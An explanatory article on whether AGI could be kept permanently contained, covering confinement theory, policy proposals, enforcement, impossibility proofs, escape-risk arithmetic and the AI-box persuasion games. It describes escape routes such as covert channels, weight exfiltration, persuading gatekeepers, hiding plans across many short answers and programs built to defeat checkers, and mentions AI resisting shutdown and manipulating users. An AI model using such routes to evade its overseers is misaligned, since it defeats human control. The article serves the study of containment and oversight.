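# Never letting AGI out of containment: whether the policy could work, and the risks of one authority enforcing it

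## What a policy of never releasing AGI would require

Permanent containment is a proposed policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. The policy would let developers build such a system, study it and perhaps ask it questions, but nobody in any country could ever release it from a controlled environment. This would apply no matter how well the system behaved or how useful its release might look.

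In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. The philosopher David Chalmers took up the argument in *The Singularity* (2010), describing how each generation of machines could create a more intelligent one. That process would end in superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. People who expect something like this, and who doubt that anyone can yet check what such a system would do if released, have an obvious reason to keep it contained.

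Containment means the technical and human barriers that keep an AI system from acting on the world, or sending information out, without permission. A container is a single controlled environment, including its computers, communication channels and staff. An escape occurs when a system acts, communicates or copies itself outside its container without permission. By this definition, a system that sends out a single unauthorised message has escaped, even if its program never leaves the container.

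European Union guidelines single out a narrower event. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, they give "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. The phrase roughly means that a copy of the model's weights leaves a secure environment. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and whoever holds the file can run the model. This is more serious than a stray message, which may do no harm, because a copy of the weights can keep running and multiplying wherever somebody has the hardware.

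### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists studied confinement long before anyone applied it to AGI. In 1973 Butler Lampson asked how to run a program so that it could pass information to nobody except its caller. Roman Yampolskiy recounts Lampson's four rules in *The AI containment problem*. A confined program must not call any other program. If it does call one that nobody has vetted, that program must be confined too. The caller must determine everything that enters the outgoing channels, including covert ones, which are paths that nobody meant to carry information, such as the noise of a cooling fan. And a supervisor must make sure that the covert channels carry only what the caller specified. So confinement has always involved somebody with the power to decide which messages are authorised. A worldwide containment authority, which would watch all developers and enforce permanent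 containment, would have the supervisor's role on a very large scale.

Chalmers applied the idea to superintelligence in a 2009 talk. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a report on David Wood's blog dw2, he considered evolution inside a monitored virtual reality both the most likely and the safest route to machines far beyond human intelligence. In this "leakproof singularity", people create the AI in a simulated world and give it no glimpse of the world outside. Chalmers was less hopeful in print, and conceded in a passage Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless because people could learn nothing from the simulated world without observing it, and observing it lets information out.

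Yampolskiy, who turned Chalmers's suggestion into a formal containment problem in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), gives no support to the idea that containment could be permanent. That paper offered a protocol for a more secure environment, but Yampolskiy hoped only that it might delay the harm while humanity drew some benefit from the system. The later *On Controllability of AI* calls powerful systems uncontainable. In a podcast interview that *Why They Disagree* (2025) examines premise by premise, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AGI to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

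In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy set a narrower goal than permanent containment. They wanted a container in which researchers could test an AGI safely and trust what they observed. They expected the first human-level system to be experimental and buggy, and noted that tests to find out whether it is dangerous may themselves be dangerous. The container has to block unplanned communication channels, protect the logs from tampering, halt the system when a tripwire fires, make every run repeatable, return the hardware to a clean state afterwards and keep parallel experiments from communicating. Disconnecting a computer from all networks does little on its own to meet these requirements, and no software available in 2016 met them all.

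They also sorted containment by how much it burdens developers. Light measures are about as much of a burden as adopting a software library. Medium ones noticeably slow the work. Heavy ones severely reduce the system's usefulness, for example by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions. A developer can tolerate heavy containment during a test, but permanent containment would keep those limits in place forever, which is why people often object that a contained AGI would hardly be worth building.

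### Four policies that share a name

People who say AGI should stay contained may mean any of four policies, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to another.

In its pure form, the policy is permanent isolation with a few vetted users. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels, perhaps with no network connection, and that only "a few trusted developers" deal with. The paper rates isolation strong on practicality and on the assurance it could give at best, but weak on scalability, because the case for it weakens as systems grow more powerful.

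It is hard to find a named author who defends permanent isolation. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) comes fairly close. It describes keeping many superintelligences in separate boxes, but the boxes are a setting for alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that people can accept. Even according to the paper, every added box raises the chance of at least one escape. Industry offers a partial and temporary case. According to Newstrends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test*, in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release "for now" and gave access only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

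**Public use under guard** is much looser. Anyone may send the system questions, but the developer keeps the weights and controls any independent action the system takes. The developers of most commercial chatbots keep the weights. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) offers a reason to control action. It argues that greater intelligence lets a system search faster among the actions already open to it, though it doesn't speed up experiments, while greater control adds new actions. Law should therefore restrict what systems control and know, more than how intelligent they are. On this account, compulsory approvals slow the most intelligent systems proportionally more, because a ten-day wait adds little to a search that takes a year but is far longer than one that takes an hour.

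Limits of this kind have a large exception, which the paper acknowledges. They cannot stop an agent that gets around the approvals before anyone responds and immediately uses the control it has gained. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes restrictions meant to give an agent less opportunity to do this. A narrow agent could act only within one domain, such as driving a car, and a separate AI that takes no actions itself would predict whether a proposed step could cause harm.

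ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, advocates **a ban on AI systems able to escape**. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) sets out a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. One of its four safety conditions is "No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment". The others forbid AIs that improve AIs, "unbounded" AIs (whose abilities the developer cannot state in advance) and general intelligence above the human level. *Note 1* (2024), a critique of the plan, accepts the breakout condition as reasonable but criticises the one about AIs improving AIs.

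The condition forbids systems "capable" of breaking out, so a system that could leave its container would violate it even if it never tried. On this strict reading, the plan rules out keeping a dangerous AGI in a secure container, which is what permanent isolation assumes is possible. Andrea Miotti, the plan's lead author, gave a softer reading in October 2024 on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He put the burden of proof on the company, which should build the environment so that breakout is impossible and must remove or constrain the ability if it finds it in a model. The company has to get rid of the model only if both efforts fail. On that reading, a better container can make the same model legal, and the ban becomes close to a strict form of containment.

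ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief for governments, proposes tougher rules. AI systems "must not be able to escape their designated environments", and a regulator could also forbid access to outside networks that the developer had authorised, if it judged the extent of the access unsafe. These prohibitions would apply to small models too, including those below the brief's compute threshold, a legal limit of 10^25 calculations used in training. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue prosecutions.

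In a set of answers about *A Narrow Path*, Wood (2024) argued for banning the ability instead of building stronger containment, because supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks and some AIs may be powerful enough to escape any confinement. Wood therefore favored forbidding certain experiments until their safety is clear. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes further and forbids states to develop superintelligence by any means, so that there would be none to contain.

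Babcock and colleagues wanted containment only during tests. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual sequence, in which developers first keep a system in a simulated environment, watch how it behaves, and then let it interact with the real world. The container has to hold for the length of the tests. After that, safety depends on the decision to release the system, and a wrong decision can do as much damage as a broken container.

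### From one box to a worldwide enforcer

Even a perfect container in one laboratory would settle very little, because it would do nothing about the systems that other teams are building. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) makes this point by distinguishing local safety measures, which secure one AI, from global ones, which ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. Boxing and alignment are both local. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on treaty design, starts from the same premise that superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere.

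Turchin and colleagues see two ways for a local measure to become global. The first AI to use it might become the only power in the world and stop all rivals, or states might spread it by international agreement. Permanent containment forbids an AI from acting on the world, including to suppress its rivals, so a policy of never releasing AGI would have to spread by agreement.

If every developer keeps its AGI contained, the first to release one gains an advantage over the rest. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) expected this to tempt corporations and totalitarian regimes. The policy would therefore need inspectors and an authority able to act on their findings. Turchin and colleagues consider a United Nations agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and conclude that AI would need much tighter and faster controls. The agency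 they describe would amount to a world government whose only task is containing AI. It would need the power to use force, possibly including cyber weapons or even nuclear ones. They thought the world would give such a body little or no support unless a spectacular accident happened first.

The last step is the weakest, because complete coverage does not strictly require one body with an army. Miotti's version has national licensing, an international agency like the IAEA, and states that also monitor one another. How much power the enforcer needs depends largely on how hard an AGI is to build. Turchin and colleagues suggest looking for a scarce ingredient. Their rarest candidate is the chip factory, and they counted around 200 worldwide. Inspectors can watch a limited number of sites if AGI needs large stocks of special chips, but they have to watch nearly everyone if it comes to run on ordinary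 hardware. Miotti similarly argues that the more widely powerful AI spreads, the more surveillance a stable world will need.

The enforcer may also want its own AI. Turchin and colleagues discuss an "AI Nanny", a limited but powerful system connected to worldwide surveillance that would prevent anyone from creating dangerous AIs. They also discuss weaker versions, such as a network of narrow AIs that act as police. They report the standard criticism of the strong version, which is that making it safe would require solving almost every safety problem it was supposed to postpone. An authority that used an AGI to enforce permanent containment would also have to exempt itself from the policy.

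### What "inside" can mean in late 2026

The early writers pictured a single machine behind a single boundary. In late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) work across the internet. Anyone can download and run open-weight models. In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* called secure containment a growing challenge because systems were becoming more agentic and gaining access to the internet.

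A chatbot on a company's own servers is "inside" only in the sense that its weights are there, since information from it reaches the public all day. An agent would need a wider boundary. Under Lampson's rule about calls, every unvetted program that an agent uses would have to be confined with it. An agent that books travel or repairs software uses many programs, so the boundary would enclose much of the internet. The number of systems to confine is also uncertain. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, points out that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that one apparent agent is often an ensemble of instances drawn from several models. A rule has to specify whether it confines the weights, each running copy, or the accounts through which the copies act.

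Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so permanent containment could apply only to models whose weights are still guarded, unless the authority meant to police every computer able to run the others. For guarded models, the authority would have to choose how strict a boundary to set. The loosest keeps the weights on secure machines but restricts nothing else. A stricter one also requires permission for a model to act independently. The strictest, which is what the pure policy means, lets information go only to vetted readers, and almost no commercial product could survive it. Agents make the middle boundary hardest to maintain. For example, Policy Gradients' *Control Failure* discusses an unintended cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models were the attackers.

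### Whether AGI is already here

A rule about AGI has to specify which systems count as AGI, and people disagree about whether current ones do. The argument that they do is based on their breadth. The strongest systems of late 2026 outperform most specialists in mathematics and programming, and they also handle law, medicine and languages. That is at least close to the definition given above, skilled performance across most intellectual work.

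Arguments for never releasing AGI usually define it by more than capability. *Keep The Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, reserves the term for systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. It would bar those systems but let people keep using passive question-answering systems, narrow tools and general systems at human level. Aguirre saw current systems as lacking at least one of the three properties. A general system, for example, still needed constant human oversight. That is now out of date, because agents work unsupervised for long stretches, though how well they do so varies a great deal from task to task. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reserved the top level of its "escape potential" scale for AGI, which it defined as a system with both the ability and the drive to break through most cybersecurity and containment.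 It is much harder to establish that a system has such a drive than that it has the ability.

A policy of never releasing AGI needs a way to identify AGI, and no measurement settles which systems qualify. Miotti complained in 2024 that intelligence can't be measured the way temperature can, and ControlAI's brief accordingly relies on compute thresholds, benchmarks and forbidden abilities, which seems wise. If today's systems are AGI, the policy would require withdrawing products from a billion users, and nobody could withdraw the open-weight models. If they are not, lawmakers must set the threshold before any system reaches it, and developers will have a strong incentive to keep their next model just below it. Babcock and colleagues warn that the first human-level system may emerge unexpectedly from a project with narrower aims, and may run without the safeguards it needs. Containment built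 after that discovery would come too late, so the policy would have to cover many systems that fall short of AGI.

### Three requirements

Permanent containment can succeed only if every container holds, which becomes less likely over time. If twenty containers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in any given year, and failures are independent, the chance that none fails over fifty years (1,000 container-years) is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, each container's yearly risk would have to fall to about one in 100,000. The policy might survive a minor escape that staff notice within the hour, but an undetected copy of the weights might end it.

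The policy must also cover **every developer**, including companies that dislike the rule, states that never signed it, and secret military projects, because one AGI outside the system would defeat the purpose of containing the rest. Evidence that developers are complying has to come from verification, the methods parties to a rule use to check that the others obey it.

Finally, **the enforcer must be competent and safe to trust**. It has to find hidden projects and stop them in time. It must also resist capture, in which a regulator serves those it regulates or its political masters instead of its mandate. These requirements conflict, because an authority with the access and force to be effective is also more dangerous if misused.

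The requirements also affect each other. The easiest way to reduce the number of containment failures is to allow fewer containers, or even just one, run by the authority itself. Wood lists this among the options for superintelligence, with only one organisation in the world allowed to develop it. A single container with the same yearly risk would have about a 95 per cent chance of lasting the fifty years. But the people who decide whether anyone else may have an AGI would then control every AGI on Earth.

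## Theoretical arguments about whether a container can hold

How long a container lasts depends on its yearly chance of failing, which nobody has measured for a system as capable as an AGI. Several writers have instead tried to work out from first principles whether that chance could ever be zero. Their best-known results are about predicting what a program will do, which is a different problem from containing it.

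### Proving that nothing leaks

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson wanted to confine any program, whatever its author had put into it. A confined program may well stop working, and it may get stuck if it tries to leak information. A ban on calling other programs would be enough to prevent leaks, but it would cover even the operating system, and Lampson called it "quite impractical". The program therefore has to call a trusted supervisor, and confinement then depends on whether the supervisor has closed every path by which information could get out.

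Closing every path requires a complete list of them. Lampson thought the number of paths "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. The note treats its six examples as a full list for the sake of a plausibility argument. One path is enough to show that a program leaks, but showing that it doesn't leak requires ruling out paths nobody has thought of. Making a path fainter doesn't close it either, because a suitable code will get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, if the program has any observable effect on a shared machine. As an easier alternative, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting how much information a path can carry.

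Leaks are also hard to notice because, unlike wrong results, they generally leave no sign. So a long record with no detected leaks is weaker evidence that a container is secure than it looks.

Half a century of work has narrowed this gap but not closed it. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that keeps other programs apart, and its developers have machine-checked mathematical proofs that it does so. They concede in *What the Proofs Assume* that proofs about the flow of information "can never be absolute". The proofs cover only the channels in a mathematical model of the hardware, and the developers know that the model omits some, in particular channels that carry information in the timing of events. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) was still working on part of the extension that would deal with timing. An AGI's container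 would include software of this kind, but also a building, a power supply and a staff, and a comparable model of those is hard to imagine.

### The halting-problem argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They rely on a result from 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can take any program, together with its input, and always determine correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. Their proof shows that a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve it:

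1. Suppose there is a procedure, call it Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether running the program on that input will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if that run ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is pure calculation. So HaltHarm causes harm if T stops, and if T runs forever it never reaches the harmful step.
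4. Give HaltHarm to Harm. An answer of "harmful" means that T stops on I, and "harmless" means that it never does.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and every input. Since no procedure can do that, Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, is arbitrarily complex. They count the machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Such a strategy would have to compute Harm, so no algorithm can carry it out.

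The mathematics is sound, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. The result depends largely on the words "and allows it otherwise" in the definition. A container that never lets the machine act meets the first half of that definition without predicting anything, and fails only the second half, which is about usefulness.

The calculation in step 3 harms nobody because, in the paper's words, a Turing machine (the idealised computer of the theory) "is isolated from the external world". The proof therefore assumes that people can isolate a computation, which is what a container is for. The discussion begins with an imagined perfect container, in which experts test a superintelligence to decide whether to let it out. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no general test could give the experts a certain answer. They quote the advice in Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* that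 an AI should stay in its box "regardless of circumstances". If nobody can certify any system as safe to release, that supports permanent containment at least as much as it counts against it.

The proof also concerns a single procedure that must work for all programs, so it leaves open whether people can predict a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same point about the halting problem. They also accept approximate methods, though they expect that even in the best case the error rate will be arbitrarily small but never zero. They are less willing to accept restricting the programs as a solution. Engineers can prove things about software that schedules trains, they argue, but a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as input to help with epidemics or climate change. That describes a machine already at work in the world, but the people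 who run a container can choose what goes into it.

### What a container can do without predicting harm

The simplest way round the theorem is to refuse whatever nobody can verify. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) examine the drawbacks of this approach in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They consider a guard, a program that inspects each output of a language model and either passes or blocks it. If the model can produce any finite text, a guard can enforce a rule without passing a forbidden output or blocking a harmless one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the rule forbids. Where no such algorithm exists, any guard that stops everything forbidden will also block infinitely many harmless outputs. The simplest such guard blocks every output. They add that this caution can itself be dangerous, because a blocked output might have been a warning or a remedy.

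Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studied a checker that reads each program before it runs and may admit it only on evidence that a machine can verify. Watching a program will eventually expose any forbidden action it takes, but no collection of checkable evidence can clear every safe program. In one of the paper's examples, a program goes through the even numbers above 2 and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

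A checker can avoid judging that program by rejecting it and admitting only programs of some plainly safe kind. To measure how many safe programs a crude rule of this sort would reject, Pérez-Acle went through every possible machine of a very small size. A rule that admits only machines containing no forbidden action let through 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. These are toy machines, and a cleverer rule would do better, but if the pattern continued, strict checking would reject a growing share of safe systems as they became more complex.

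The theoretical obstacle matters more often when programs are written to defeat the checker. About 1.6 per cent of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and watching each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one whose status Pérez-Acle could establish. But seven of eight checkers failed every time against programs written to consult the checker and then do the opposite of what it predicted. The eighth, which succeeded, ran each program for its entire time allowance. A contained AGI trying to get out would be more like the programs written to defeat the checker than like random ones.

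The same result weakens a common reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, that real computers are finite and the halting problem applies only to idealised ones. Every question about a finite machine has a computable answer, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is never wrong must, on some programs, run for about as long as the program itself is allowed to run.

A container can also restrict actions directly. Amer and colleagues compare the guard with a monitor, which sees each action just before it happens and can stop it. Nobody can tell from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever take a harmful action. But if someone has listed the harmful actions, and the monitor sees and controls every action, it can stop all the harmful ones without interfering with the rest. A machine with no network connection is safer for a similar reason, because nobody has to predict what it would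 send.

This works less well for a system that only talks, such as an Oracle AI, which is contained and may only answer questions. If the harm lies in what a message leads its reader to do, the monitor has to judge the message before delivering it, which brings back the original difficulty. The system's keepers can control precisely when it speaks and to whom, but they have much less control over the effects of its answers.

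In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building systems that always stop after a limited number of steps. A second program then judges each finished output, so nobody has to predict what the system will produce. If the judge rejects an output, the user gets a harmless stock answer instead. They acknowledge that the hard part is writing the judge, which would have to capture what people value. The guarantee of stopping can also fail when engineers run a model in a loop, as in an agent, unless the step limit covers the whole loop.

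### Broader claims of impossibility

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, goes well beyond containment and argues that people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". The proof for direct orders uses a paradox. If an AI is ordered to disobey, obeying means disobeying, and disobeying means obeying, so no AI can follow every possible order. That is true, but it is equally true of people, and it has no bearing on whether a container can hold an AI.

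Yampolskiy's argument depends mostly on the standard of certainty it uses. He holds that where human existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety", so any remaining risk counts as failure. Later in the paper, though, he allows that people might trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial while presenting "only a limited degree of risk". These two positions are hard to reconcile.

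Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that system would also work for weaker ones. But a proof that no solution exists for it doesn't rule out solutions for weaker systems. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and leaves the cases in between, which would include the first AGIs, to future work. On containment itself, Yampolskiy reports general agreement that limiting a system's capabilities is at best a temporary measure. This may well be right, but Yampolskiy is summarizing opinion here and doesn't derive the claim from a theorem.

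Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* relies heavily on Yampolskiy and on Alfonseca and colleagues. It describes five limits on control: incompleteness, indeterminacy, unverifiability, incomputability and incorrigibility. It defines complete control as the ability to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it is safe in every possible situation. By that definition, any system that surprises its makers is not under complete control. Yet a strong chess program that constantly surprises its programmer never moves a rook diagonally, because a few lines of separate code reject illegal moves.

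Most of the five limits concern what goes on inside the system. Haider argues that nobody can write down morality as a set of rules, that an AI may resist being shut down, and that a system cannot in general prove that a more powerful successor will behave well. Haider concludes from the last of these that no containment can be foolproof. But containing an AI doesn't require proving anything about its mind, and people have more reason to contain an AI if they can't trust its goals. Haider ends by recommending imperfect containment with monitoring and human oversight, a sensible conclusion that is much milder than the title suggests.

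*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) overreaches in the same way. Under Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting problem, no single method can decide a non-trivial question about the behavior of every program. The paper concludes that evaluating any such property of "a Turing-complete AGI" is undecidable. But the theorem doesn't rule out proving something about one particular AGI, especially one designed with the proof in mind.

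None of these arguments gives a failure rate. Amer and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem puts no lower limit on how often a guard will err in ordinary use. A container might in principle hold for a very long time, but we can't tell how likely that is from a theorem about all programs.

### Whether a contained AGI would be worth having

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, put Chalmers's remark that a leakproof system would be pointless more bluntly. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they imagine burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them, and write, "Such an AI is safe, but useless." People want advanced AI for its cures and inventions, and any path that lets an invention out of the container can let other things out too.

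They then imagine an AI that may talk only to one person, Alice, who uses its advice to build new technology. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. At that point, they argue, she has become the AI's arms and legs. She could follow every rule and still build a machine that does something nobody wanted. The AI wouldn't have to persuade her to release it, a possibility that people have tried out in role-plays.

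The objection is surely right that a system that affects nothing benefits nobody. But it overstates the danger when it says that people lose the safety once they let the AI affect the world at all. A yes-or-no answer and the plans for a factory both let the AI affect the world, but a hostile system could do far more with the plans. The objection also assumes that people cannot check the AI's output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence's invention to a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to deceive. The comparison seems fair for a superintelligence, but less so for an AGI that merely matches skilled people, because other skilled people could review its work. So the objection is weakest against the earliest contained systems and would grow stronger as they improved.

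One reply is to keep the answers very short. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) offers two designs for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and one of them limits how much information the oracle can transmit. The paper assumes that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users, and both designs are meant to be safe anyway. An earlier paper, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), found that even restricting an AI to answering questions presents "considerable challenges".

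Suppose doctors write eight treatment plans, all of which they consider acceptable, and the oracle picks one. It has sent three bits of information, since three yes-or-no choices distinguish eight options. A hostile oracle can pick the worst plan, but the doctors are protected because they examined every possible output beforehand. They could never do that for a page of free text. But the oracle can't suggest a ninth plan, and new ideas are a large part of what people want from an AGI.

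Many short answers can also carry a lot of information between them. If 500 containers each answered a hundred such questions a day, they would send out 150,000 bits a day in total, about as much as 3,000 words of ordinary text. A system that remembered earlier questions might spread a harmful plan over many answers that each looked innocent. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. The same rule would help here, though identical copies of a model might still make matching choices without communicating.

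Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is an oracle that chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. One way to do this is to erase some answers at random before anyone reads them and score the system only on those, so that it gains nothing by influencing a reader. Because the scoring has to happen without anyone seeing the answer, the design suits questions whose answers will become known anyway, such as how much rain will fall next month. It is much less suited to an open-ended request, such as one for a new drug.

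Another reply is that people can sometimes check an answer without trusting whoever produced it. The clearest case is mathematics, where a computer can check a proof step by step. Pérez-Acle points to proof-carrying code, where each program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules and a checker rejects any program without one. A valid proof can be written in many ways, however, so the choice among them could carry a message. The keepers could almost eliminate this risk by revealing only that the theorem is true. But no comparable check exists for most of what people would want from an AGI. For example, a drug can pass every test that anyone thought to run and still cause harm ten years later.

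A third reply is that even a container that will fail one day is useful, because researchers can study the system in the meantime and may learn enough to make a later release safe. This is a good argument for containment during testing, but it gives little support to permanent containment, which rules out any release and requires the container to keep working after researchers have learned everything they can.

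### The arithmetic of "never"

Suppose there are N containers, each with the same chance p of an escape in any year, and that one escape does not change the chance of another. The chance of at least one escape in t years is then 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t). With 500 containers and a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent for each, this is 39 per cent in the first year and about 99 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.999^(500 × 10)). The expected number of escapes over the ten years is five.

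With 500 containers, keeping the chance of any escape over ten years to 1 per cent requires a yearly chance of about 2 in a million per container. A single container could meet the same limit with a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000, which is 500 times higher. The table gives the chance of at least one escape from 500 containers at several rates.

| Yearly chance per container | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
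|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 2 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

If the yearly chance of an escape stays constant at any value above zero, an escape becomes certain in the long run. For the policy to have a real prospect of lasting forever, that chance has to keep falling at a fast enough rate. If the chance of an escape from any of the containers is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly chances add up to 2 per cent, and the policy would probably hold. If the chance falls more slowly, to a half of 1 per cent in the second year, a third of 1 per cent in the third, a quarter of 1 per cent in the fourth and so on, the sum grows without limit and an escape will eventually happen, though it may take an extremely long time.

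Nobody could confirm an escape rate of 2 in a million per container-year by observing containers. If something has not happened in n trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its chance per trial is below roughly 3 divided by n. To show that the rate is below 2 in a million, the authority would need 1.5 million container-years without an escape, which would take 3,000 years with 500 containers. It would also need to be sure it had noticed every leak, which Lampson gave reasons to doubt. Confidence in such a low rate would therefore have to come from the design and from proofs about it, and those proofs depend on a model of the hardware that may be incomplete.

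Dropping the assumption of independence can make the outlook better or worse. Suppose all 500 containers use the same software, and the only danger is a single flaw that would open every one of them, with a 0.1 per cent chance of coming to light each year. The chance of any escape in ten years falls to about 1 per cent, because there is in effect only one container. But if the flaw comes to light, all 500 systems escape together, so the expected number of escapes is still about five. On this calculation, identical containers are better if a single escape would be fatal, but containers should differ if people could deal with one escape at a time.

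Ignorance about the rate has a similar effect. The basic design might be sound, with a true chance of escape of practically zero, or faulty, with a chance of 0.2 per cent a year per container. If both are equally likely, the average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of an escape within ten years is about 50 per cent instead of 99. The 99 per cent figure is right only if people somehow know that each container carries an independent 0.1 per cent risk.

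A more serious problem is that the formula treats an escape as a random failure, like a light bulb burning out, whereas a hostile AGI would look for ways to escape. Amer and colleagues show that an average error rate is a poor measure of safety against an adversary. If a share α of all uses comes from an adversary, who gets something harmful past the guard with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ each time, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however rarely the guard errs in ordinary use. With a hostile AGI in the container, every output comes from the adversary, so α is 1. The guard's safety then depends on σ, and a good record with cooperative systems gives little information about σ.

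The yearly chance of escape would also change over time. Copies of one model that looked for a way out would tend to find the same one, and a system that had already escaped might help the others. Developers would keep putting more capable systems into containers designed for weaker ones, so the yearly chance would rise unless the containers improved at least as quickly as the AI.

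## Experiments on gatekeepers and on models' ability to spread

Theory gives no failure rate for containment, but researchers can test two things that affect it. One is how well a gatekeeper, a person who talks to a contained system and can release it, resists persuasion. The other is whether an escaped system could keep itself running and spread. The earliest tests were games between volunteers.

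### The AI-box games

People who wanted to keep AI in a box sometimes argued that a gatekeeper could always say no. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI in a private text chat, with a doubter as gatekeeper. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. The two players in each game had to talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper did not release the AI.

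After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for the experiment. The person playing the AI may lie and manipulate, but may not offer real money or make real threats. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses it. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by any means, including refusing outright or dropping out of character. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

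Some of these rules make the gatekeeper's job harder than it would be under well-run containment. The AI player decides the result of any test, so if the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one and both players must assume it is real. The gatekeeper also decides alone and may not consult friends. A containment authority could test the cure, require several signatures and end any conversation that worried it.

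Yudkowsky played five games in all, and Justin Corwin later played 26. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, each man won his release on "many - but not all" occasions; it gives no exact counts. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers approached him, while Corwin approached his gatekeepers and set no time limit.

The games are very weak evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would give way. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, so his opponents were neither a random sample nor trained staff. They also knew that letting a human out of an imaginary box would harm nobody. A superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, though, so the real rate could be higher or lower than in the games. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper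 and one as the AI, and then rewrote the rules, so the result may depend heavily on who plays and how.

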